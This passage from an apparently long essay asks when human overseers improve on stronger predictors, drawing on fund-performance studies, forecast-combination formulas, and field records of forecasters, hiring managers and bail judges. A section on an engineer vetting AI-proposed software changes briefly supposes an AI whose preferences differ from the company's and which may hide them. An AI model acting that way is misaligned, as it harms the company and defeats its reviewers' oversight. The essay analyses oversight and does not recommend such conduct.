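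The estimate that 75 per cent of funds have zero alpha is hard to reconcile with average returns. In Fama and French's sample, which overlaps heavily with the one behind that estimate, the average fund's alpha after expenses was −0.93 per cent a year. If three-quarters of funds had zero alpha and almost none had positive alpha, the remaining quarter would need an average alpha of about −3.7 per cent a year. It seems more likely that many of the "zero-alpha" funds trail by about a percentage point a year and that the test can't detect a shortfall that small.

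Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, reached a similar view through simulations in which the method classified 65 per cent of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent as zero-alpha funds. The cause is again noise in fund returns. A fund that trails by 1 per cent a year for ten years, with 5 per cent noise, has an expected t-statistic of only −0.63, and its p-value could easily be above 0.5.

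### Skill in dollars

All these tests measure skill as a percentage of the money a manager runs. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measure it as the dollars a fund takes from the market in a year, calculated by multiplying its alpha before expenses by its assets. By this measure the average fund added about $3.2 million a year. Large differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years, while rankings by percentage return mostly change within a year or two.

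Two funds that each charge 1 per cent show how the measures can disagree. Before expenses, one with $50 million beats its passive portfolio by 3 per cent, and one with $10 billion beats its passive portfolio by 0.2 per cent.

| | Small fund | Large fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Alpha before expenses | 3% | 0.2% |
| Alpha after expenses | 2% | −0.8% |
| Dollars added before expenses | $1.5 million | $20 million |

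The small fund is better for its clients, and any test based on percentages would rank its manager higher, but the manager of the large fund takes 13 times as much money from the market. If her percentage alpha is falling only because her fund is growing, as in Berk and Green's model, her dollar total can stay steady for years.

For the industry as a whole, the two measures conflict less than they seem to. The average fund in Fama and French's sample had $648 million, and Berk and van Binsbergen's $3.2 million is about 0.5 per cent of that. Fama and French's three-factor estimate of alpha before expenses, weighted by the money in each fund, was 0.13 per cent with a standard error of about 0.33, so a true figure of 0.5 per cent would be only slightly more than one standard error away. The comparison is approximate because the studies use different samples and benchmarks, but Fama and French's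 "close to zero" and Berk and van Binsbergen's $3.2 million could both describe the same modest advantage.

The dollar measure also has weaknesses. A few giant funds can account for most of the average, and a small benchmark error for a very large fund becomes millions of dollars of apparent skill. By Sharpe's arithmetic, other investors must lose whatever the funds gain.

### Little skill left for investors

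Fama and French, who are among the researchers most sceptical of active managers, still needed real differences in skill to explain returns before expenses, which counts against step 4. If their estimate is right, about one manager in six beats a comparable passive portfolio by at least 1.25 per cent a year after trading costs. Kosowski and colleagues, using a method that exaggerates skill, and Berk and van Binsbergen, using a different measure, also find managers who improve on the market price. The British results are less clear because they depend on which simulation is used.

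Nearly all the tests show that investors gain little from this skill, and that they have gained less since the 1990s. Fees take most of the value that the better managers add, so neither this finding nor the average net return shows whether managers can spot mispriced shares.

A stronger reply from defenders of step 4 is that nobody can identify the skilled managers in time to use them. The power calculation and the pension plans' hiring record both support this. An institution that wanted to let only the best people overrule the market price would struggle to choose them, because a manager with a true alpha of 1.25 per cent would retire long before her record proved her skill. But this difficulty comes from the noise in share returns, and it would be smaller wherever each judgement could be checked against a clear outcome.

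## When a weaker judge should overrule a stronger predictor

An institution that could pick out its skilled managers would still have to decide how far to let them move the market's estimate. Someone who forecasts worse than a price or a model on average can still improve on it if she tends to be wrong on different occasions. In 1969, J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger worked out how much weight her forecasts should get and tried the idea on two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. According to the summary in a 2010 reprint of their paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*, a mixture of the two sets can have a lower mean squared error than either.

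### The best weight on the weaker forecaster

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive the result for a company with two forecasts of its sales, one from a statistical model and one from its regional sales managers. Let a be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the model's errors and h that of the managers' errors. Let r be the error correlation, which is 1 if the two always miss together in the same direction and 0 if their misses are unrelated. Neither forecaster leans high or low on average. The company starts from the model's forecast and moves a fraction w of the way towards the managers' forecast. Its mean squared error is then

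(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the managers:

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah)

Suppose the managers' errors are twice as large as the model's (a = 1, h = 2) and the correlation between the two is r = 0.3. The managers' forecast then has a weight of (1 − 0.6) / (1 + 4 − 1.2), or about 0.11. If the model forecasts sales of 100 and the managers forecast 110, the company should plan for about 101. Over many forecasts, combining the two this way lowers the average squared error by about 4 per cent, from 1 to 0.96.

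The denominator is always positive unless the two forecasts are identical, so the weight has the same sign as the numerator. The weight is positive only if r is less than a/h, which here is 0.5. If r is exactly 0.5, the weight is zero and the company should ignore the managers.

If managers look at the model's forecast and only add random mistakes to it, their forecast deserves no weight because it contains nothing new, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) point out in *Too similar to combine?*. Its errors are still correlated with the model's because it inherits them. The correlation is a/h, where a and h are the standard deviations of the model's and the managers' errors.

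A weight of zero also expresses in numbers the idea that a predictor is efficient relative to an observer. The lecture notes show that the company can estimate w by regressing the model's past errors on the past gaps between the two forecasts. If w is zero, knowing whether the managers' forecast is above or below the model's doesn't help the company predict whether the model is too low or too high. That matches Arbital's definition, but only for the information in the managers' forecasts. The managers may know something about a particular case that their usual forecasts don't reflect.

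The table gives the best weight for several experts working with a predictor whose error size is 1.

| Expert's error size | Error correlation | Best weight on the expert | Fall in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% |

The expert in the last row is the least accurate of the five, but she helps far more than the expert in the row above, whose errors are half the size, so an organisation that chose its overseers by accuracy alone would pick the wrong one.

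When r is greater than a/h, the best weight on the managers' forecast is negative. With a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.7, it is −0.18, so if the managers forecast 110 and the model 100, the company should plan for about 98. Radchenko and colleagues explain that both forecasts then usually miss on the same side and the weaker one misses by more, so the truth probably lies beyond the stronger one. Someone who knew this about the managers could use their forecasts to predict the model's errors, but letting them override the model would move the plan in the wrong direction.

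### When the predictor improves

Now suppose the company buys a model whose errors are half as large, while the managers' errors stay the same size and r stays at 0.3. The threshold a/h falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is below r. The best weight on the managers' judgment becomes −0.01, which is effectively zero, so they no longer help.

But r need not stay the same. In the original example, the model's squared error of 1 consists of 0.6 that it shares with the managers and 0.4 that is its own. If the new model removes all of its own part, its squared error falls to 0.6 and the managers can no longer improve on it, even though its typical error has shrunk by less than a quarter. If it removes the shared part instead, its squared error falls to 0.4, but the managers should still get a weight of 0.09, and they reduce the squared error by 9 per cent, which is more than before. So a better predictor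 makes its overseers redundant sooner if it improves by removing mistakes they could have caught.

Share prices are a hard case because neither the market nor the manager can foresee most of next year's news, so both will be wrong when it arrives. If 95 per cent of the price's squared error comes from such shared surprises, and a manager's errors are typically twice as large as the price's, her forecast should get a weight of about 0.016 when averaged with the price. Using that weight reduces the squared error by less than a tenth of 1 per cent. An improvement that small could still be worth money to someone trading large sums, but it would be very hard to detect in her record.

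### Adjusting and replacing

The fourfold difference in squared error between model and managers matters a great deal if the company lets the managers replace the model's forecast instead of adjusting it. With a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.3, these are the results:

| What the company does | Weight on the managers | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the model's forecast | 0 | 1.00 |
| Moves a tenth of the way to the managers' forecast | 0.11 | 0.96 |
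| Moves a fifth of the way | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Moves halfway | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Replaces the model's forecast | 1 | 4.00 |

The managers have useful information in every row, but they improve the forecast only if the company moves it less than about a fifth of the way towards theirs, which is twice the best weight. With the better model, replacing its forecast with the managers' would multiply the squared error by 16.

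An overseer who can only accept a forecast or replace it with her own may therefore do harm in ordinary cases even if she has something to contribute. She could do some good if her organisation instead gave her forecast a small fixed weight. We can't tell from a record of failed overrides whether she has something to contribute, because replacing a forecast can fail even when adjusting it would help.

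Equal weights suit forecasters of similar quality, so the forecasting literature's practical advice to use plain averages doesn't fit an overseer of a much stronger predictor. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and finds that plain averages are hard to beat. But it also cites work by the economist Allan Timmermann showing that their success depends heavily on how the forecasters' error variances compare. In the example, averaging beats the model alone only if the managers' errors are less than about 1.46 times as large as the model's.

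Plain averages also do well because people have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and the estimates are unreliable. Radchenko and colleagues show that they are least reliable when the forecasters are about equally accurate and make nearly the same errors. With r = 0.95 and a = 1, the best weight on the adviser is 0.5 if h is 1, but −0.375 if h is 1.1. A small mistake in measuring h would therefore lead the company to move away from advice that deserved equal weight.

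The estimates are more stable when one forecaster is clearly better, but the company still needs a long record. In the original example, where the managers' weight is 0.11, the company would need about 90 forecasts with known outcomes before the weight's expected t-statistic reached 2. For monthly sales, that takes seven and a half years. A fund manager with an alpha of 1.25 per cent a year needed 64 years to reach the same expected t-statistic.

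The main assumptions the formula makes about errors, according to Wang and colleagues, are that the forecasts are unbiased, that the sizes of their errors don't change over time, and that the harm from an error depends on its square, whichever direction it is in. A known bias is easy to remove. If managers always forecast 5 units too high, the company can subtract 5 before combining the forecasts. The other two assumptions cause more trouble, because an overseer is most useful when conditions have just changed or when a mistake in one direction does far more harm than a mistake in the other.

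### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula might put the chance that a certain man goes to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent. If you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, however good its record. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

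Radchenko and colleagues also study the best weight when someone has information that predicts the errors in a particular case. Suppose the sales managers hear that a big customer has gone bankrupt, which will throw the model's forecast off by d but not their own. If a, h and r describe the remaining errors, the weight becomes

w = (a² − rah + d²) / (a² + h² − 2rah + d²)

With a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.3 as before, and d = 5, the weight on the managers' forecast rises from 0.11 to 0.88. The model's squared error is 26 and the managers' is 4, so even replacing the model's forecast with theirs is a large improvement. If the managers know how much business the customer brought in, they can do better still by subtracting that amount from the model's forecast, which brings the squared error back to 1. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) makes the general point that correcting forecasts in this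 way can improve single forecasts as well as combined ones.

The formula for the average case doesn't conflict with Meehl's example, because an expert may deserve almost no weight on most days and nearly all of it on a few. But she has to know which days these are, and Meehl and his colleagues warned that people think they see broken legs much more often than they occur.

Overriding the model on a false alarm adds error. Suppose that in 100 forecasts the model is off by 5 in two cases because it lacks a relevant fact, and that the managers replace its forecast whenever they think they have found such a case. Each correct override reduces the total squared error by 22, and each mistaken one increases it by 3. If they catch both real cases, they still come out ahead with up to 14 mistaken overrides. But if the missing fact throws the model off by only 2, a correct override reduces the total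 by just 1, and the managers must be right more than three times out of four to come out ahead. Replacing the forecast is therefore rarely worthwhile when the missing fact has only a small effect.

People override too often partly because a strong disagreement feels like evidence of a broken leg. In the original example, if the errors follow a bell curve, the managers will differ from the model by 4 or more about once in 25 forecasts, even without any special information. Suppose the model forecasts 100 and the managers forecast 104. The outcome will average about 100.4 and will be above 100 about two times in three, so the managers will often feel that they were right to object. But replacing the model's forecast with 104 raises the expected squared error from about 1.1 to about 14, because 104 is usually much too high even when the outcome is above 100.

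Meehl's case avoids this problem because the broken leg is a separate fact that anyone can check and whose effect is obvious. An overseer who can name such a fact has a better reason to override than one who only disagrees. Field records of overrides could show how often people keep to this distinction in practice.

### Blocking bad proposals

People who oversee AI systems often don't make a forecast of their own, but instead approve or block a proposed action. The harm from a mistake also depends heavily on its direction, so squared error is the wrong measure. Wang and colleagues describe research by Graham Elliott and Timmermann which found that the best weights for combining forecasts change a good deal when errors in one direction do more harm.

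Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a company's software. Of these, 990 are good and gain 5 units each, and 10 are bad and lose 1,000 units each. If the company accepts them all, it gains 4,950 units and loses 10,000, for a net loss of 5,050 units.

An engineer now reviews every proposal. She blocks 6 of the 10 bad ones and mistakenly blocks 99 of the good ones. The 891 good changes that get through gain 4,455 units and the 4 bad ones lose 4,000, for a net gain of 455.

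She is right about 89.7 per cent of the 1,000 proposals, whereas 99 per cent of the AI's proposals are good. Of the 105 proposals she blocks, 94 per cent are good. Yet her vetoes turn a large loss into a small gain. A count of her correct judgements is misleading because, like a count of funds that beat their benchmark, it ignores how much is at stake each time.

A good change gains the company 5 and a bad one loses it 1,000, so the company should block any proposal with more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of being bad. Before the engineer reviews them, 1 per cent of proposals are bad. Of those she approves, 0.45 per cent are bad, which is just low enough for the company to accept them, compared with 5.7 per cent of those she blocks.

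The engineer's real contribution is 455 units, because the company could reject everything the AI proposes and end with zero. The 5,505-unit gap between her result and the unchecked one overstates it. If she caught only 5 of the bad proposals, the total would be −545 and the company would do better to switch the AI off. If she had an independent 60 per cent chance of catching each bad proposal, she would catch 5 or fewer in more than a third of such batches. Her time also counts, and a review that cost half a unit per proposal would use up the whole gain.

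The overseer looks much more valuable if the bad proposals are less harmful. If each one loses 400 units, the company gains 950 units without her and 2,855 with her. Overseers add most when the AI is worth using without them but still makes mistakes that lose much more than a needless refusal would.

These results depend on blocking being safe. When the engineer rejects a change, the company loses only the 5 units it might have gained, and the software keeps working as before. A doctor who blocks an AI system's recommendation to operate may have no safe alternative, because the patient could die while waiting. Her mistaken refusals might then do as much harm as the AI's errors, and the count of correct judgements would be a much better guide.

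Above all, the engineer must be able to tell bad proposals from good ones. If she blocked 105 proposals at random, the total would be about −4,520, which is better than −5,050 only because fewer proposals would go ahead. Random blocking can never bring the total above zero. The total rises above zero only if she lets through bad proposals less than half as often as good ones. In the example, she lets through 40 per cent of the bad ones and 90 per cent of the good ones.

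The correlation between the engineer's errors and the AI's matters here too. The AI rated all 10 bad proposals as good when it put them forward, so the engineer must recognise some of them as bad. If she learned the job from the same examples as the AI, or relies on its explanation of each change, the bad proposals may look as good to her as they did to the AI. She might still approve 90 per cent of everything, and a record of 89 or 90 per cent correct judgements would not show that she no longer caught more bad proposals than she would by chance.

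The bad proposals need not be mistakes from the AI's point of view. Arbital also defines instrumental efficiency, meaning that an agent's plans always serve its own preferences at least as well as any plan you can think of. An AI could meet that standard and still propose changes that harm the company, if it prefers something that the company does not. The engineer would need to notice that the result was bad for the company, not find a better way of getting what the AI wants. That might be easier in some cases, though an AI with different aims might also have reason to hide them.

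## Field records of experts overruling a model or a default

At many companies, staff adjust statistical sales forecasts. The companies' databases keep the original forecast, the adjusted one and the eventual sales, so a researcher can check whether each change helped. Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, but these records show what happens when a person sees a formula's prediction and can change it, as an overseer can. Similar records exist for hiring managers, bail judges and fund managers, although the outcomes are harder to score.

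### Company forecasters

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and watched the meetings where managers approved changes. On average, the companies adjusted 75 per cent of their software's forecasts, and the food company adjusted 91 per cent. The retailer's four forecasters handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week and adjusted about 8 per cent.

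At the three companies other than the retailer, people's adjustments to the software's forecasts lowered the average absolute error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it. Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising it. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, because sales came in below the software's original forecast.

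Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments do better because they take courage. Senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so a forecaster needs a good reason to make it, such as reliable news of an event missing from the software's data. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were still doing their job. Optimism made the increases less accurate, especially when forecasters estimated the effect of a promotion that their marketing colleagues were excited about.

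Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if these three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the adjustments would have lowered the average error by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. That probably overstates the benefit of the rule, because they chose it after seeing the results and their measure of error penalizes forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. Forecasting 100 when sales are 50 counts as a 100 per cent error, but forecasting 50 when sales are 100 counts as only 50 per cent. The software's forecasts were also weaker than they could have been, because the companies sometimes fitted its methods to only six months of sales.

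When the retailer's forecasters increased a forecast, the average error rose from 32 to 65 per cent, and 83 per cent of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction. But interviews showed that the forecasters were often not trying to predict sales. They wanted a number that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, and would raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 for that reason. A score based on accuracy counts this deliberate safety margin as a mistake. The aim was sensible, but the forecasters had never worked out how much risk of empty shelves was acceptable or checked whether they were ordering too much.

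Later work is somewhat less favorable to the forecasters. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Large reductions again did well and increases again did badly. But there was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This casts doubt on the idea that large adjustments succeed because they are based on reliable news. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias improved them, which suggests that part of the forecasters' error was consistently in one direction.

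#### When overrides raise profit

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm used forecasts to manage the stock. Letting merchants override those forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

An experiment like this is better evidence of cause than a comparison of adjusted and unadjusted forecasts, because forecasters choose which forecasts to adjust. It also confirmed that a gain in accuracy need not increase profit. The result comes from one chain, and the benefit varied with a product's profit margin, its age and the size of its supplier, so other companies may gain less or nothing. The merchants also changed only an input to the algorithm, which still made the stocking decision, so they came closer to adjusting a predictor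 than to replacing it.

### Hiring managers and a job test

Hiring managers usually had to accept or reject a test's rating of a person rather than adjust a number. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that employed people in the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

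Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because workers spent their first several weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. The ratings predicted how long workers stayed. Among those who had already left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

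A manager made an exception when she hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Hoffman and colleagues calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing her exceptions by the most she could have made with the same applicants. The average was 22 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in this rate was associated with hires staying 6 to 7 per cent less time, even compared with other managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

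Adopting the test also helped less where exceptions were more common. Testing lengthened stays by about 26 per cent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent at a location one standard deviation above the average.

At the six firms with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, which could have made up for shorter service. A bigger weakness is that their data showed who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, she appears to have overruled the test when she had followed it. The finding on length of service held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this should happen less often.

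The comparison is also between managers who made many exceptions and managers who made few. It implies that the frequent overrulers should have made fewer, but it doesn't show that the best number was zero. A manager who overrules the test twice a year because of something striking in an interview could be right both times.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers usually can't judge an exception by comparing the person the manager hired with the person she passed over, because the second person goes to work somewhere else and nobody learns how long he would have stayed. This is an example of the selection problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

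Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this problem because some of the applicants whom managers passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed about 4 per cent longer, but that difference is too uncertain to mean much. Applicants who are still looking for work a month later may not be typical, but these comparisons also favour the test.

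The problem is more severe in bail decisions. A judge decides whether a person charged with a crime should go free until trial. The court finds out whether he turns up and whether the police arrest him again only if the judge releases him.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants. They agree on releasing 70, of whom 12 miss court or get arrested. The judge also releases 10 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 4 of them miss court or get arrested. The misconduct rate among the defendants she releases is 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. The algorithm would have released 10 others, whom the judge kept in jail.

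| Of the 10 she detained, how many would have misbehaved | Algorithm's misconduct rate | Judge's misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 22.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 27.5% | 20% |

Whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm depends entirely on ten people the records don't cover. In a study of real bail decisions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on what was assumed about the detained defendants. The two extremes were that none of them would have misbehaved and that all of them would have.

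### Bail judges and a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that an algorithm can do much better than a bail judge working alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges who see an algorithm's recommendation improve on it. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of all cases and in more than half of those where the algorithm recommended detention.

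Judges override the algorithm in some cases because of their preferences, not their predictions. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people will release more defendants than the algorithm recommends, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same proportion. Any difference then comes from choosing different people.

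Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes using the court's rotation of judges, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random. If judges who release 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants see 14 per cent of them misbehave, and judges who release 90 per cent see 15 per cent, then a judge who released all of them would probably see about 16 per cent, because both groups of judges get similar defendants. The algorithm would get the same rate if it released everyone with a low score. They did this at many score cutoffs to match every judge's release rate.

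On average, the misconduct rate under the judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent, about six people, did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to reject by tossing a coin.

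#### Whether the good judges were lucky

Six good records among 62 judges could be due to chance, like the best records among thousands of fund managers. The average judge in these data released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of around 16 per cent, luck would typically move a judge's measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues allowed for this error when they estimated the shares of good and bad judges.

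The researchers also found evidence that the good judges drew on something the city's algorithm did not use. They trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' own release decisions from the facts that the city's algorithm used. The good judges did better than this imitation, so their advantage must have come from something outside those facts. The other judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that whatever else they considered made their decisions less consistent and less accurate.

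Good judges are still far easier to identify than good fund managers. If we treat the algorithm's misconduct rate as known exactly, a judge whose true rate differed from it by 2.4 points would need about 1,100 cases for her expected t-statistic to reach 2. That would take about six years at this court's average caseload, and less for judges who work there full time, whereas a good fund manager would need decades to reach the same t-statistic.

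#### What the good judges did differently

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about the same amount of experience and similar political affiliations. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

All the judges in this city had access to the same information. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and warnings from court staff about mental illness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. After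 hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

Angelova and colleagues also surveyed the judges about how they set money bail. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and what the defendant could afford.

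These results assume that the judges' job is to prevent misconduct among the people they release, as the law there requires, and that the extrapolation to defendants nobody released is sound. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in other ways or defined misconduct differently. They also cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which doctors departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors again did no better than chance.

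#### Why people follow recommendations

How often a judge follows an algorithm is an unreliable sign of how often she agrees with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because she can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

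Elections affected judges in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. They returned to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers are catching mistakes therefore has to look at what happened in the cases where they objected, rather than rely on how often they did.

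### Fund managers' purchases and sales

A fund's return combines the results of its manager's buying and selling decisions. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) separated the two for 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016, using data on 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. The portfolios averaged $573 million, and most belonged to a single large client such as a pension fund.

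The researchers compared each purchase with putting the money into another share the manager already held, chosen at random, and each sale with selling a different holding, also chosen at random. They adjusted returns for the four factors in Carhart's model. Over the following year, the shares managers bought beat the random alternative by nearly 1.2 percentage points, but their sales did about 0.8 points worse than random sales.

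The shares these managers sold tended to do better than the ones they kept, and their clients would have been better off if the managers had chosen what to sell at random. Choosing at random takes no skill, so someone who reliably does worse than that is making a predictable mistake. If a manager sells as much as she buys, by value, poor sales would cancel about two-thirds of the gain from good purchases. Her overall return would show only a small advantage, and a researcher who saw only that return would miss both her skill at buying and her mistake in selling.

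Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers paid less attention to selling than to buying. One manager told them that "Selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea." Managers sold their best and worst performers at rates more than 50 per cent higher than shares with middling returns, as though they noticed only the extremes, but they did not do this when buying. A manager's sales cost almost 1.8 percentage points a year compared with random sales in the periods when she was most inclined to sell the extremes, and nothing in the periods when she was least inclined to.

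Company earnings announcements make managers look at shares they might otherwise have ignored. Sales on those days did more than 1.5 percentage points better than sales on other days, and beat the random alternative. Purchases did about equally well on both kinds of day. The managers apparently knew how to sell well but usually didn't make the effort.

These managers were better than most, beating their benchmarks by about 2.6 per cent a year on average. Inalytics, which supplied the data and employs one of the researchers, monitors portfolios that its clients or the managers themselves submit. The 1.2-point gain from buying therefore can't be taken as typical of the industry. Their strong performance also makes their poor selling more striking, since less able managers have no obvious reason to sell better.

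### What the useful overrides had in common

Extra information helped only when people could tell which parts of it mattered. The bail judges all read the same reports, but only about one in ten used them to improve on the algorithm. Many of the company forecasters knew about promotions and price changes that the software didn't, but their optimism about those events often made the forecasts worse. Meehl's broken leg is an easy case because it clearly rules out a trip to the cinema. A judge who reads that a defendant has an out-of-state address also knows something the algorithm doesn't, but has to guess what it means.

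The evidence for making few, large corrections is mixed. Company forecasters' small adjustments mostly wasted time, and hires stayed longer when hiring managers overruled the test less. But the good judges overrode the algorithm as often as the bad ones, so a limit on the number of overrides would also have restrained the six judges who improved on it.

None of these researchers varied how soon people learned their results, so their studies don't test whether quick feedback helps. The forecasters learned their companies' sales within months but kept making over-optimistic increases, perhaps partly because they had no record of why they had made each change. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the two researchers observed did so effectively. A forecaster who sees that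 an increase was wrong can't learn much if she has forgotten whether it came from a customer's order or a hunch.

Fund managers may learn even less from their sales. One manager told Akepanidtaworn and colleagues that he or she deleted a company from the research list after selling its shares, which makes it hard to notice when a sale was a mistake. Yet the improvement on earnings days happened without any change in feedback, so attention was enough, at least for people who already had the skill.

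The predictors in these records were simple. The bail algorithm added up points for a few facts about each defendant, and the job test was a questionnaire. A more sophisticated model might not have been much harder for the good judges to beat, because Angelova and colleagues found that the points system predicted misconduct about as well as a machine-learning algorithm similar to Kleinberg and colleagues'. The good judges had an advantage because they could use information in the report that the algorithm didn't. An AI system that could read the whole report, including the notes on mental illness and the charge descriptions, might remove much of that advantage.

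## Experiments in which people check a stronger AI system

The bail records couldn't show how detained defendants would have behaved, but in an experiment researchers can choose questions whose answers they already know. They can then compare people alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's answer and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI arrangements it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

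The experiments used different measures of performance, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.64. The table compares people with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
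| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| AI stronger than the people | −0.54 |
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

The second row covers experiments in which people checked a stronger AI. People who saw the AI's answer did 0.74 better than people alone but 0.54 worse than the AI, so they closed nearly three-fifths of the gap between people alone and the AI. They would have closed all of it by accepting every answer. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero.

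The 2024 analysis mostly covered systems built for a single prediction task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated it for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents found and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the second gap to 0.20. The agents may have misread some papers, since the checks on their work covered only small samples.

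Only 54 of the experiments behind the 2026 analysis also measured how the AI performed alone. The others can show that AI helps people, but not whether human involvement improves on the AI's own results. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this.

These averages usually count every mistake equally. By that measure, the engineer in the earlier example who blocked a few ruinous software changes would look worse than having no engineer.

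### How people misjudge advice

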